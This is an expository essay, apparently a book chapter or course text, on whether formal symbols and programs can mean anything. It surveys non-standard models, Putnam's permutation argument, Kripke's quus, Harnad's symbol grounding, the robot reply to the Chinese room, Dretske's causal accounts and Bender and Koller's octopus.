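The machine uses 15 signs, so there are about 1.3 trillion ways to assign the 15 familiar meanings to them. Most of these codes produce nonsense or falsehoods. A code that makes every output true is rare, and Haugeland took it to reveal a real connection between the signs and the numbers. Such a code also lets us predict the machine's output. If the machine starts a line with `7 4 0 1`, which the second code turns into "9 − 6 =", we can predict that the next sign will be `×`, the sign for 3.

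This is good evidence that the form of a system limits what it can mean. But Haugeland considered only codes that rearrange the ordinary meanings of arithmetical signs. Many more interpretations are possible if readers may choose any subject matter, as when the hyphens in the p-q system stood for powers of two.

Haugeland thought that, outside mathematics, truth was not enough to judge an interpretation, because the outputs also have to make sense in their circumstances. Suppose a machine with sensors produces a symbol whenever a rabbit runs past. Reading that symbol as a report of a flaming giraffe would be perverse, but the evidence against this reading comes from the rabbit and the sensors, and the machine's rules could be the same without them.

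### Meaning as a role among symbols

According to *conceptual role semantics*, the meaning of an expression is its role in a whole system of expressions, including the inferences that lead to it and from it. For example, one rule for "and" lets us infer "P and Q" from P together with Q. Two more let us infer P, and infer Q, from "P and Q". If these rules are sound, "P and Q" must be true when both parts are true and false when either part is false. Mastering the rules is enough to learn everything about what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence, without anyone having to point at an object.

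`Grandparent` is a harder case. In the resolution proof, a `Grandparent` statement followed from two linked statements about parents, but a statement about fourth powers can have the same role. A defender can reply that a richer system would exclude the arithmetical reading, since clauses about birthdays and inheritance, for example, would not fit numbers in any obvious way.

The computer scientist William Rapaport developed a theory of this kind, which he calls *syntactic semantics*. *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007) starts with two sets, an agent's symbols and the things in the world that they stand for. The relations between the sets are semantic. But an agent can use only its own internal representations of those things, and these belong to the same system as its symbols. Rapaport defines syntax as the study of relations within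 a single set, so the links between the symbols and the representations count as syntax, and a computer can handle them.

Rapaport's example from psychology is Stanislas Dehaene's proposal that people represent numbers as words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a mental number line. All three consist of activity in neurons, yet the number line gives the words and numerals an interpretation. Rapaport thinks we understand one system through another that we already understand. The series of systems has to end somewhere, and he thinks it ends in one that we understand only through the relations among its own parts.

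Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, believed her breakthrough came when she learned that everything has a name. According to Rapaport, this let her sort her concepts into words, objects and the relation of naming. He models such knowledge in a program called SNePS, which stores concepts as points in a network. One point is linked to the word "humans", another to "mammals", and a third represents the belief that the first kind is included in the second.

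Critics object that such a network is like a dictionary in which every word leads only to more words. Rapaport replies that the brain is in the same position, since everything we learn about the world reaches us as patterns of neurons firing. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people can inspect the world without representing it. But water running over Keller's hand changed what her neurons did, and it has no such effect on a dictionary's entry for "water". A critic can therefore agree that all her representations were inside her head and still think that the water helped to make some of them about water.

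The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle use "syntax" and "semantics" differently. Rapaport (2010) replied in *Yes, She Was!* that Ford had misunderstood the theory. The definitions still matter, because Searle meant by "syntax" the handling of symbols by their shapes, while Rapaport includes any relation between two things in the same mind, even the relation between a name and a representation of what it names.

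### What a running program adds

Chalmers's parody about recipes and crumbly cakes relied on the fact that a running program is a physical process, a point he develops in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. His definition of running a program requires only the right pattern of causes and leaves meaning out. Engineers can check for that pattern without asking what the machine's states represent, and a machine that follows randomly chosen rules may have no sensible interpretation.

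Chalmers then argues that most mental properties depend only on this causal pattern, so any system with the right pattern would have them. Many other properties, such as flying, depend on more than the pattern, since an aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern of causes among its parts as one in the air. Harnad (2012) disagrees with Chalmers in *The causal topography of cognition*, arguing that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

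Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend partly on a thinker's surroundings, such as knowledge and, on some views, belief. Computation can provide only the part of these that depends on the brain. This exception matters a great deal for reference. A machine that proves Ada is Cleo's grandparent would go through the same causal steps if its symbols stood for 2, 4 and 16 instead. If the symbols are about a family in one case and numbers in the other, something outside those steps must make the difference.

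### Numbers beyond all the numerals

Arithmetic is a good test of how much axioms can settle. The standard axioms, named after the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, describe 0, the step from each number to its successor, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. In *first-order* logic, "all" ranges over individual objects, not over sets or properties of them, so induction becomes a separate axiom for each property that a formula can express.

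Now add a constant, c, and an endless list of new axioms: c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, and so on. These look as if they must contradict the rest, but they do not:

1. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many of the new axioms.
2. Ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection of them. If a proof uses the axioms up to c ≠ 1,000, let c be 1,001.
3. The axioms in any one proof are therefore true together under some interpretation, so no proof can end in a contradiction.
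4. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that if a set of first-order axioms does not lead to a contradiction, some interpretation makes all of them true.

So there is an interpretation in which every Peano axiom is true and c is larger than every ordinary number. It has a successor, c + 1, and a predecessor, c − 1, but counting down from it never reaches 0. The interpretation still contains this number if we drop the name c and the extra axioms. Logicians call such an interpretation *non-standard*.

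Induction does not rule out a non-standard interpretation, because the induction axioms cover only properties that a formula in the language can express. Zero is an ordinary number, and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary, so induction would show that all numbers are ordinary if it applied to this property. But no formula in the language means "ordinary" in this sense. Replacing Peano's axioms with every true first-order sentence of arithmetic does not help either, because the same four steps produce another non-standard interpretation.

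A program that derives theorems from Peano's axioms would print the same theorems whichever interpretation its user had in mind. It could give correct answers about every sum and every prime even though its axioms do not exclude nonstandard numbers such as c.

### Shuffling cats and dogs

A non-standard interpretation contains extra objects. The *permutation argument* keeps the same objects and changes only which symbols stand for which. Suppose that Tom is a cat, Rex is a dog, Tom is asleep and Rex is chasing him in a rather unfair game. We can swap the two animals throughout:

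| Symbol | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "cat" | applies to Tom | applies to Rex |
| "dog" | applies to Rex | applies to Tom |
| "sleeps" | applies to Tom | applies to Rex |
| "chases" | Rex chases Tom | relates Tom to Rex, in that order |

Under the shuffled interpretation, "Tom is a cat" is still true, because "Tom" now stands for Rex and "cat" applies to Rex. "Rex chases Tom" is also true, because "chases" now relates Tom to Rex. "Rex sleeps" is still false. "Every cat sleeps" keeps its truth value, because the shuffle moves the sleepers along with the cats.

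The method works for any number of objects. If we swap the objects in any way and change what every name, predicate and relation stands for to match, every sentence in the language keeps its truth value, so we could not tell from a complete list of true sentences which interpretation was intended. Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who made most use of this argument, later strengthened it by letting the new meanings vary with the circumstances. For example, "cat" might apply to cherries in a situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, but to cats in one where a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on any tree. With suitable choices for the other words and situations, "A cat is on a mat" would then be true in exactly the same possible situations as before.

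### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman noticed a related difficulty half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell had proposed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, much as a blind person could learn the layout of a picture without learning its colours. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

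Newman first explained what it means for two systems to have the same structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots whenever those people know each other, the people and the dots have the same structure, because each person matches one dot and acquaintance matches the lines. Logicians now call such systems *isomorphic*. In one of Newman's examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but the other two pairs are strangers, so the dots and lines form a ring.

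Any four things form a ring under some relation. For example, we can define a relation that holds between a teapot and a trombone, the trombone and Paris, Paris and the Moon, and the Moon and the teapot, and between no other pairs. So if we know only that *some* relation arranges four things in a ring, we know only that there are four of them. The claim becomes informative when somebody specifies the relation, as in "these four people form a ring of acquaintances", but specifying it takes more than structure.

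The objection applies directly to a formal system whose symbols have no meaning yet. If no name or predicate has a fixed meaning, the axioms require only that some objects and relations fit the pattern they describe. If the axioms are consistent, any collection with a suitable number of objects can be made to satisfy them.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two versions of Russell's view, and how far the objection reaches depends on which one we accept. In the first, we know only that some relations or other make our theory true, which amounts to knowing how many objects there are. In the second, our knowledge singles out a particular structure and is far from trivial.

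Some words may also already have meanings. In philosophy of science, a theory's *Ramsey sentence* replaces words such as "electron" with "there is something such that" but leaves observational words such as "red" alone. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) calls it a confusion to think that Newman reduced such a sentence to a claim only about how many things exist. The sentence also requires the theory to agree with what people observe. If a few of a program's symbols had meanings from some other source, we could learn a good deal about the world from its axioms even if they didn't fix the meanings of the other symbols.

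### Putnam's argument

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) used results like these to argue that the problem extends to all language. He began with a puzzle that the logician Thoralf Skolem had discussed in 1922. The usual axioms of set theory imply that there are too many real numbers to pair off with the whole numbers. Yet if those axioms are consistent, they have an interpretation that contains only as many objects as there are whole numbers. Both can be true because we can pair the interpretation's "real numbers" with the whole numbers from outside, but that pairing is not one of the objects inside the interpretation.

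A natural response is that the axioms fail to capture what we mean by "set", but our understanding does capture it. Putnam asked what understanding could add if we don't believe in mysterious mental powers. It seems to add only the way we use the language, which includes the theories we accept and the observations we make. He argued that these are not enough either:

1. Imagine an ideal scientific theory that agrees with every observation anyone could make.
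2. The theory is consistent, so some interpretation makes it true.
3. We can adjust that interpretation so that words for observable things stand for the right things.
4. It now satisfies everything that our theories and observations require, so nothing seems to be left that could make it the wrong interpretation.

If that is right, an ideal theory about electrons could not be false, since some acceptable reading would always make it true. Most people would find this absurd, because we might have the best possible evidence and still be wrong about what exists.

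Putnam extended the problem to the idea that brains compute in an inner language, "mentalese". If a brain's understanding of mentalese consists only of running a program, and the program deals only with what is inside the brain, it is hard to see how mentalese symbols could stand for anything outside the brain.

Putnam thought it was a mistake to imagine a language whose use is completely settled but which still lacks an interpretation, so he did not conclude that "cat" fails to refer to cats. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he wrote. He held that understanding a mathematical theory means mastering ways of verifying its sentences and requires no prior connection to mathematical objects. On this view, theorem provers have a surprisingly good claim to understanding mathematics, since checking a proof is a way of verifying a sentence. But Putnam also allowed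 for some creativity in finding new ways to verify things. In science, he added, verification comes in degrees and applies to whole theories, so a proof checker would have very little of what is needed to understand a sentence about cats.

### Can anything exclude the unwanted readings?

One answer is to use a stronger logic. In *second-order* logic, axioms can refer to all sets of numbers, so induction no longer depends on which properties have formulas. The ordinary numbers form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Second-order induction implies that this set contains every number, so c cannot exist. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two systems satisfying axioms of this kind are isomorphic. The axioms therefore fix the structure of the numbers, but they don't determine which objects the numbers are, since shuffling the objects leaves the structure the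 same.

Putnam replied that second-order axioms do this only if "all sets" really means all of them. The logician Leon Henkin had described interpretations in which the phrase covers only some sets and every formal derivation remains correct. A person might know which interpretation is intended, but a program that only follows the rules of derivation would do the same thing either way. Checking Dedekind's proof in Lean would not show which interpretation is intended, because the theorem would still be true under one that left out some sets.

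A different answer is that causes fix reference. Perhaps "cat" refers to cats because encounters with cats led people to use the word. Putnam dismissed this as "just adding more theory". A causal theory of reference contains the word "causes", and we can reinterpret that word along with all the others.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) argued that this reply missed the point. A causal constraint requires the interpretation itself to respect the causal links between words and things, not just to make a sentence about those links true. Lewis admitted that a sceptic can go on demanding an interpretation for every new explanation and never lose the debate, but he pointed out that this doesn't make the sceptic right.

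This reply seems good. It also shows that the formal results leave open whether a real connection between "cat" and cats excludes the shuffled reading, since such a connection need not appear in any list of sentences.

Lewis himself preferred another constraint, that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because they follow real divisions in nature. Silver objects form a more natural class than green ones, and both are far more natural than a random collection. He gave the example of a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to it, as he had just done, but we would need a special reason to assume that a simple word stands for it.

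If natural classes attract reference in this way, they might also help fix what a program's symbols refer to. This would not help much with the grandparent proof, because parenthood and squaring are both natural relations. A much larger system, with thousands of clauses about birth, ageing and inheritance, might have only one natural interpretation. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether that would be enough for its symbols to refer to families without any contact with families.

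The formal results cannot show that programs are worse off than people, because they apply to any list of sentences, including everything a person believes. If they proved that a program's symbols refer to nothing in particular, they would prove the same about ours. Since we do talk about cats, either something besides our sentences connects us to them, or, as Putnam thought, it is a mistake to demand a further connection. Searle's supporters can accept the first option, but they have to explain why a computer could not have the same connection.

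### Is pure mathematics an exception?

It matters which objects our words stand for when we talk about cats, but it may not matter in pure mathematics. Frege and Hilbert argued about this by letter after Hilbert published his *Foundations of Geometry* in 1899. Hilbert gave axioms about how points and lines are related and treated those axioms as a definition, without first explaining what a point or a line is. He is said to have remarked that one should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" with "tables, chairs and beer mugs".

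Frege objected that axioms should be truths, and that a sentence cannot be true until its words have meanings. He complained that Hilbert's definitions did not let him decide whether his pocket watch was a point. Hilbert answered that a theory is only a framework of concepts and their relations, and that anyone may apply it to whatever fits, even if the "points" are love, law and a chimney sweep.

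Projective geometry, the geometry of perspective, supports Hilbert's view. In a projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. Exchanging the words "point" and "line" turns each of these statements into the other, and it turns every theorem about the plane into another theorem. Proving such theorems doesn't require a program or a geometer to know which objects are the points.

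But Frege reasonably replied that Hilbert's axioms describe a condition that many different systems can meet, and do not pick out any particular points. We can accept this and still agree with Hilbert that the condition is what geometers want to study. On that view, a theorem means that whatever meets the condition also has some further feature. The permutation argument is then no objection to this view, because a shuffled system meets the same condition.

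Arithmetic is harder to treat this way. We want its axioms to describe one structure, the ordinary numbers, but the first-order axioms also admit structures that contain c. We also use numbers to count. Someone who knows every structural fact about the number series, but does not know that the third numeral goes with a group of three apples, is missing something basic about numbers. Frege thought an account of numbers had to explain such uses. Newman's objection raises another difficulty. If arithmetic were only the claim that some objects have the right structure, it would amount to nothing more than the claim that there are infinitely many things.

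So pure mathematics is only a partial exception. Mathematicians often have no reason to care which objects make up a structure, and in those cases a program lacks nothing important if its symbols refer to no particular objects. But it still needs some grasp of which structure the axioms are meant to describe, and first-order axioms alone don't determine that for arithmetic.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about doing sums. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have made a mistake, because until now you have used "plus" to mean *quus*:

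- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All your past answers agree with both functions. If you meant quus, the correct answer to the new question is 5. Appealing to a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of stones and then counting them together, doesn't settle which function you meant, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" to mean ordinary counting only for heaps below a certain size. The p-q system's rule can be reinterpreted in the same way. Someone might take "add a hyphen" to mean "add a hyphen unless there are already 57", and his derivations would look normal until the rows became long enough.

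An eight-digit calculator accepts 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, and testing them all at a million sums a second would take more than 300 years. Even those tests would not cover nine-digit numbers, and infinitely many functions agree with addition on the smaller numbers but differ on the larger ones.

We could open the calculator and look at its circuits. If they add column by column, carry where necessary and have no special step for 57, then the calculator is not using a separate rule for large numbers. That is better evidence than any list of answers. Kripke replied that a real machine is finite and can break. Suppose a worn-out part makes the calculator display 5 for 68 + 57. Its circuits did what circuits in that condition do. This is a malfunction only because the calculator was supposed to add, and that standard comes from the people who designed it and use it.

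People have the same difficulty. We make mistakes, and we would die before we finished adding two numbers with a trillion trillion digits, so the answers we are disposed to give do not perfectly match addition. Kripke concluded that no fact about a person taken alone makes it true that she means addition by "+". Other people treat her as meaning addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong.

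Many philosophers think this conclusion is premature. One alternative, suggested by Lewis's idea about natural classes, is that "plus" stands for addition unless something in a person's use of the word counts against it, because addition is a more natural function than quus. If that explains what a pupil means by the plus sign, it could also explain what the plus sign on a calculator means.

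## What would connect symbols to the things they stand for?

A real connection between the word "cat" and cats might rule out the shuffled interpretation. *Grounding* is such a connection between a system's symbols and what they stand for, without dependence on an outside interpreter. The symbols in a book have meaning because readers understand them. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a formal system's symbols could avoid being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" in this way.

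### A Chinese dictionary without translations

Suppose someone wants to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. She looks up a word, finds three more she does not know, looks those up, and never reaches a word she understands. Harnad thought this would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible, for a person who already has a language. People have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of their own language, their experience of the world and some idea of what the writers were likely to write about. He thought nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and that a purely symbolic program has to do that. In a footnote, he added that having all of Chinese literature, including every Chinese computer program, would not help.

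Harnad also blamed the frame problem on the lack of grounding. A program may answer questions about a scene very well and still get wrong whether a phone exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. If a programmer adds the missing fact, he wrote, the program has only linked its symbols to more symbols, as a dictionary does. This diagnosis is doubtful, because Reiter's axioms let a program without sensors infer that the phone is still there, while a robot with a camera cannot see the phone after the robot leaves the room.

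A program such as a theorem prover can be useful even if its symbols are ungrounded. Harnad considered grounding a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general, since an automatic dictionary can serve its users well without understanding the words in it.

### From horses and stripes to zebras

Harnad proposed to build symbols up from the senses:

1. **Icons.** A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps a copy of that shape, called an *iconic representation*. By laying one copy over another, it can judge how much two horses differ in appearance.
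2. **Category detectors.** Copies are not enough to identify a horse, because there are far too many of them and they shade into those of mules and donkeys. The system therefore learns which features separate horses from the animals it might confuse with them, and filters out the rest. The result is a *categorical representation*.
3. **Elementary names.** The system attaches the label "horse" to whatever this detector picks out, and "stripes" to whatever another detector picks out.
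4. **Composed names.** It can now define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". The new word has a connection to zebras through the two old ones.

Someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise her first zebra from the definition "a striped horse". The Chinese dictionary gives the same definition, but its entry leads only to more Chinese words.

Harnad argued that labelling things reliably is not enough for meaning. A system that produces "horse" whenever it sees a horse has only an "inert taxonomy", and we have no reason to take its output as the statement "This is a horse." To make statements, it must also combine its names by rules, as a symbolic program does. He thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the detectors, so his design joined neural networks and symbolic programs, the two main approaches to AI at the time.

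The design answers the shuffling argument fairly well for words like "horse". We could replace `horse` with `G0017` throughout such a system, and the detector would still respond to horses. That behaviour would be evidence against reading `G0017` as a word for the square of a number.

It is less clear that detectors can fix a meaning exactly. A horse detector might also respond to a donkey on a dark night. We want to say that the system has made a mistake, but we could instead say that its word means "horse or donkey in the dark" and that it was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Harnad discusses a similar example from Saul Kripke, in which people might have introduced the word "gold" while looking at fool's gold, a mineral that resembles gold. Harnad thought that "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, even if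 every sample so far had been fool's gold. But their detectors responded to fool's gold, so if Harnad is right, something besides the detectors helps to determine what the word refers to.

Another objection was that many categories have no features that all their members share. Wittgenstein had made this point about games, which include chess, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall. Harnad answered that nobody had looked for the shared features properly, since introspection is a poor way to find them and learning programs were new. Neural networks have since learned to recognise thousands of kinds of object in photographs, which supports him at least for things that people identify by sight.

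### How many words need a connection of their own?

If composed names can get their meaning from elementary ones, a system needs detectors for only part of its vocabulary. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues estimated that share in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). They treated each of several English dictionaries as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to each word it helps define.

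A toy dictionary with eight words shows the method. It takes words such as "not" and "like" for granted.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse with stripes |
| pony | small horse |
| horse | big animal |
| animal | living thing like a horse |
| stripe | coloured line |
| line | thin stripe |
| big | not small |
| small | not big |

No definition uses "zebra" or "pony", so we can delete both and still define every other word. If this left other words unused, we would repeat the step, but here it does not. The six remaining words form what the researchers called the *Kernel*.

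We need to ground only three of these six words, because their definitions form three circles: "horse" and "animal", "stripe" and "line", and "big" and "small". Someone who learns one word in each circle from experience can work out the rest from the definitions. For example, if she learns "horse", "stripe" and "big", she can work out "animal", "line" and "small", and then "pony" and "zebra". Any choice of one word from each circle works, so this dictionary has eight smallest grounding sets, each with three words.

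In the real dictionaries, the Kernel contained about 10% of the words. The smallest sets that could define everything else contained about 1%, and each dictionary had a huge number of these sets. About three quarters of the Kernel belonged to one group, the *Core*, in which a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. Children learn the Core words earlier than the rest of the dictionary, and people use them more often.

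The 1% figure is a result about definitions and doesn't measure what people need to understand a language. Dictionary definitions often give only a hint to readers who already know a good deal. Defining "animal" as "living thing like a horse", for example, would not tell a learner whether a beetle is an animal. The study does show that a small grounded vocabulary could in principle be enough to define many other words, which also matters for people who have never seen or heard much of what they talk about.

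### The robot reply

Supporters of the *robot reply* to the Chinese room want to put the computer inside a robot with cameras, wheels and arms. The robot could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing one, handling it and watching people eat.

Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, binary digits appear on a paper tape in the corner of the room, and the man follows a rule book to process them. He does not know that the digits come from a video camera. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, some of the symbols he hands out drive the robot's motors. He has more work to do, but he still does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concluded that sensors supply only more symbols.

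Fodor agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought the right causal connections to the world would be enough, and that Searle had shown at most that one strange arrangement, a man sitting in the robot's head, fails to provide them. In 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor went further and argued that the man does not even run the program, because in a proper machine each symbol must directly cause the next, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps "the most desperate" criticism he had received. He had a point, since the man was following the program's steps exactly as intended.

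Fodor's earlier reply is better. Searle asks whether the man can tell where the digits come from, but a causal account of meaning does not require him to. A photograph of Turing is of Turing because of how light reached the film, even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a robot that says it is in the clock room. The sentence is about that robot because the robot's location helped cause it, regardless of what a listener thinks. The digits on the tape could likewise be about hamburgers without the man knowing it.

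That leaves two difficulties. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right causal connections were, and Harnad complained that finding them is nearly the whole problem of explaining the mind and can't be solved by plugging a camera into a finished program. Searle could point out that the robot reply abandons strong AI, because if a robot needs a causal link to hamburgers in order to understand "hamburger", running the right program is not enough. The philosopher Tim Crane accepted this. He thought Searle would soon work out what the symbols meant if Searle began to act among Chinese speakers, and concluded that thinking cannot be just symbol manipulation.

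Grounding might still leave out the conscious grasp of meaning. Harnad wrote in 1990 that a robot with all our abilities to recognise and describe things would be as close as we could hope to get, but with no guarantee that it had subjective meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2012 he was arguing that even a grounded robot might lack the feeling of understanding.

### Do adding machines add?

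The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a causal link between a symbol and a thing was not enough, because the symbol's meaning also has to make a difference to what the system does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

Dretske (1986) argued in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* that computers do not even do arithmetic. They move electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, so people do the adding and use the machine as an instrument. A symbol carries information in the full sense only if it matters to whatever handles it.

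Dretske's most discussed example was a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. The smell produces a state in the dog's brain that makes its tail wag. Because this state occurs when marijuana is near, it means, in one sense, that marijuana is present. But Dretske denied that the dog *believes* there is marijuana in the suitcase, because he thought the state's meaning played no part in causing the wagging. In his view, a person who smells marijuana and raises a finger does so because of what the smell means.

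He used learning to explain how a meaning can cause anything. A ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together. A person who has experienced this connection now goes to the door when the bell rings. The connection changed her brain, so what the bell means helps to explain what she does.

Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as the Mark of the Mental"), objected that dogs learn in this way too. Suppose a dog, Hasso, learns to run to the kitchen when he hears a bell, because his owner always rings it when there is food there. By Dretske's reasoning, the bell's meaning explains why Hasso runs. If the owner then starts ringing the bell only when it is raining, the bell means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concluded that behaviour depends on the meaning that a person or animal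 has learned to associate with a sign, not on the meaning that the sign has. Likewise, nobody shouts "Fire!" on hearing a fire warning in a language she has never learned.

This is a good argument against drawing the line between people and dogs. It is a weaker argument against requiring learning, since Hasso runs to the kitchen today because the bell used to go with food. An adding machine has no such history, because no group of seven things ever changed its circuits in a way that explains what it does when someone presses the 7 key. The engineers did the relevant learning and built the circuits according to what they knew about numbers.

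Dretske later made history a condition of having genuine beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem case, Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of you created by chance when lightning strikes. He would talk like you and find his way to your house, but on Dretske's account he would have no beliefs because he lacks the right origin, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money. Many people find this hard to accept, and anyone who holds the ability account has to reject it, since Swampman can do everything you can. The condition does not rule out beliefs in machines, because a machine that learned from its dealings with the world could have the history that an adding machine lacks.

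### Counting and the use of numbers

In a 1991 exchange published in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Larry Hauser argued that his own calculator, which he named Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. He believed that every ground for denying that Cal calculates would also exclude some people, or would leave us unable to tell whether anyone else thinks.

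Against Dretske, Hauser pointed out that a person blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and that red is a quality sighted people see in things. If each word needed its own link to the senses, many of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant little or nothing to her. Dretske could use the dictionary studies to answer this objection, because a few words linked directly to the senses might be enough to give the others meaning.

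Numbers are a harder case for any causal theory, since nobody can see or touch the number two. A defender might say that we mean two by "2" if we can apply the numeral to pairs of things. Hauser replied that this condition is easy to meet. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the number of times she carried a digit while adding. Cal can count key presses and the repetitions of a step in its program. For example, a calculator might multiply 7 by 6 by adding 7 repeatedly, with a counter that tracks these real events and stops the process after six additions.

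That connection is very limited, because the counter tracks the calculator's own steps and nothing else the user types has to match anything. In the same exchange, Rapaport answered that pocket calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense of the word.

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein argues that a game with signs is mathematics only if the signs are "also employed in mufti" (civilian clothes), meaning that they are used outside mathematics too. He illustrates this with a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when someone happens to press its keys or an animal walks over them. He adds that changing one arrangement of chairs into another is not a logical inference if the arrangements have no use in language apart from the change. By the same reasoning, 25 × 20 = 500 is arithmetic because people who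 have 25 boxes of 20 eggs expect to find 500 eggs.

Wittgenstein's requirement that mathematical signs have a use outside mathematics could be met indirectly, even though much of modern mathematics seems to have no such use. If numerals and words such as "all", "not" and "between" are used outside mathematics, definitions can connect more remote signs to them, much as a dictionary defines some words by means of others. A mathematician who works on 24-dimensional spaces may never apply her theorems, but she can count to 24 and knows three-dimensional space from moving around in it.

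Machines can meet part of the requirement. A self-service till counts the coins a customer puts in, subtracts the price and pays out the change. Its numerals therefore have a use outside calculation, which the till partly carries out itself. A theorem prover that derives the same subtraction from Peano's axioms does nothing comparable unless someone connects it to a till. Dretske would still say that the till's circuits are arranged as they are because its designers knew about money, not because the till learned anything.

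### Meaning from the designer

The same complaint applies to the detectors in Harnad's proposal. In 2005 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of work on the grounding problem and proposed a condition for solving it, which they called *zero semantical commitment*. A machine must not start with built-in meanings or get them from anyone who already understands the symbols. It is allowed to have sensors, a body and the ability to learn. They examined eight proposals and judged that none met the condition.

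Harnad's proposal fails because his network learns to recognise horses from examples "paired with feedback indicating their names", and whoever provides the feedback already knows which animals are horses.

The condition may be too strict, because children also learn words from people who know them. Still, it seems reasonable to require that a machine's symbols not depend on a teacher forever, and that learning start somewhere without one. Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad had explored this in a 2001 paper with simulated creatures that lived on mushrooms. Some creatures learned by trial and error which mushrooms to eat, which to mark, and which to return to because they needed both treatments, with their food supply as the only feedback. Others learned the last category from the signals for the first two, much as a person can learn "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". The creatures that learned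 from signals soon outcompeted those that had to work everything out for themselves. Taddeo and Floridi could object that the programmers had decided which mushrooms were good to eat. But nature determined what was good for our ancestors to eat, and this does not seem to make their words any less meaningful.

The AI researcher Luc Steels thought that experiments with robots had already finished the job. His 2008 paper had the title *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* In his best-known experiment, Talking Heads, two software agents looked through cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard and played a guessing game:

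1. The speaker chose one shape and looked for a feature that set it apart, such as being red or being on the left.
2. It produced a word for that feature, inventing one if necessary.
3. The hearer guessed which shape the speaker had chosen.
4. If the guess was right, both agents strengthened their link between the word and the feature. If it was wrong, they weakened the link, and the speaker revealed the shape so that the hearer could learn.

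Over thousands of games with changing partners, the agents arrived at a shared vocabulary that no person had given them. This avoids much of the objection about feedback, because the agents learned from success in the game instead of from a teacher who knew the words. Steels's team still chose the game, the goal and the features that the cameras could measure. The experiments are convincing evidence that machines can connect words to shapes and colours by themselves. But to solve his problem, Harnad wanted a system that can recognise and describe everything its symbols refer to on a human scale, and a vocabulary for shapes on a whiteboard falls far short of that.

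Some computer scientists prefer a version of the problem that does not depend on such judgements. In *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, Johnston and Williams ask which kinds of reasoning a system can do under given restrictions on its internal symbols. One of their test questions is which letter an upside-down M resembles. A purely symbolic program cannot answer unless someone has given it the answer or a description of the letters' shapes. They also note that Harnad's original complaint does not cover neural networks, because it applied to systems whose parts we can systematically interpret. A network's inner units develop in whatever way improves its performance, and they usually do not correspond to particular things.

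A language model will generate the statement that an upside-down M looks like a W. This is poor evidence that it understands shapes, since many people have written the same thing in the text it was trained on.

### Can text alone connect words to things?

Training a language model is close to the experiment in Harnad's footnote, in which a learner receives a whole literature and nothing else. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that such a learner could not acquire meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies from patterns in the messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one speaker in the other's place.

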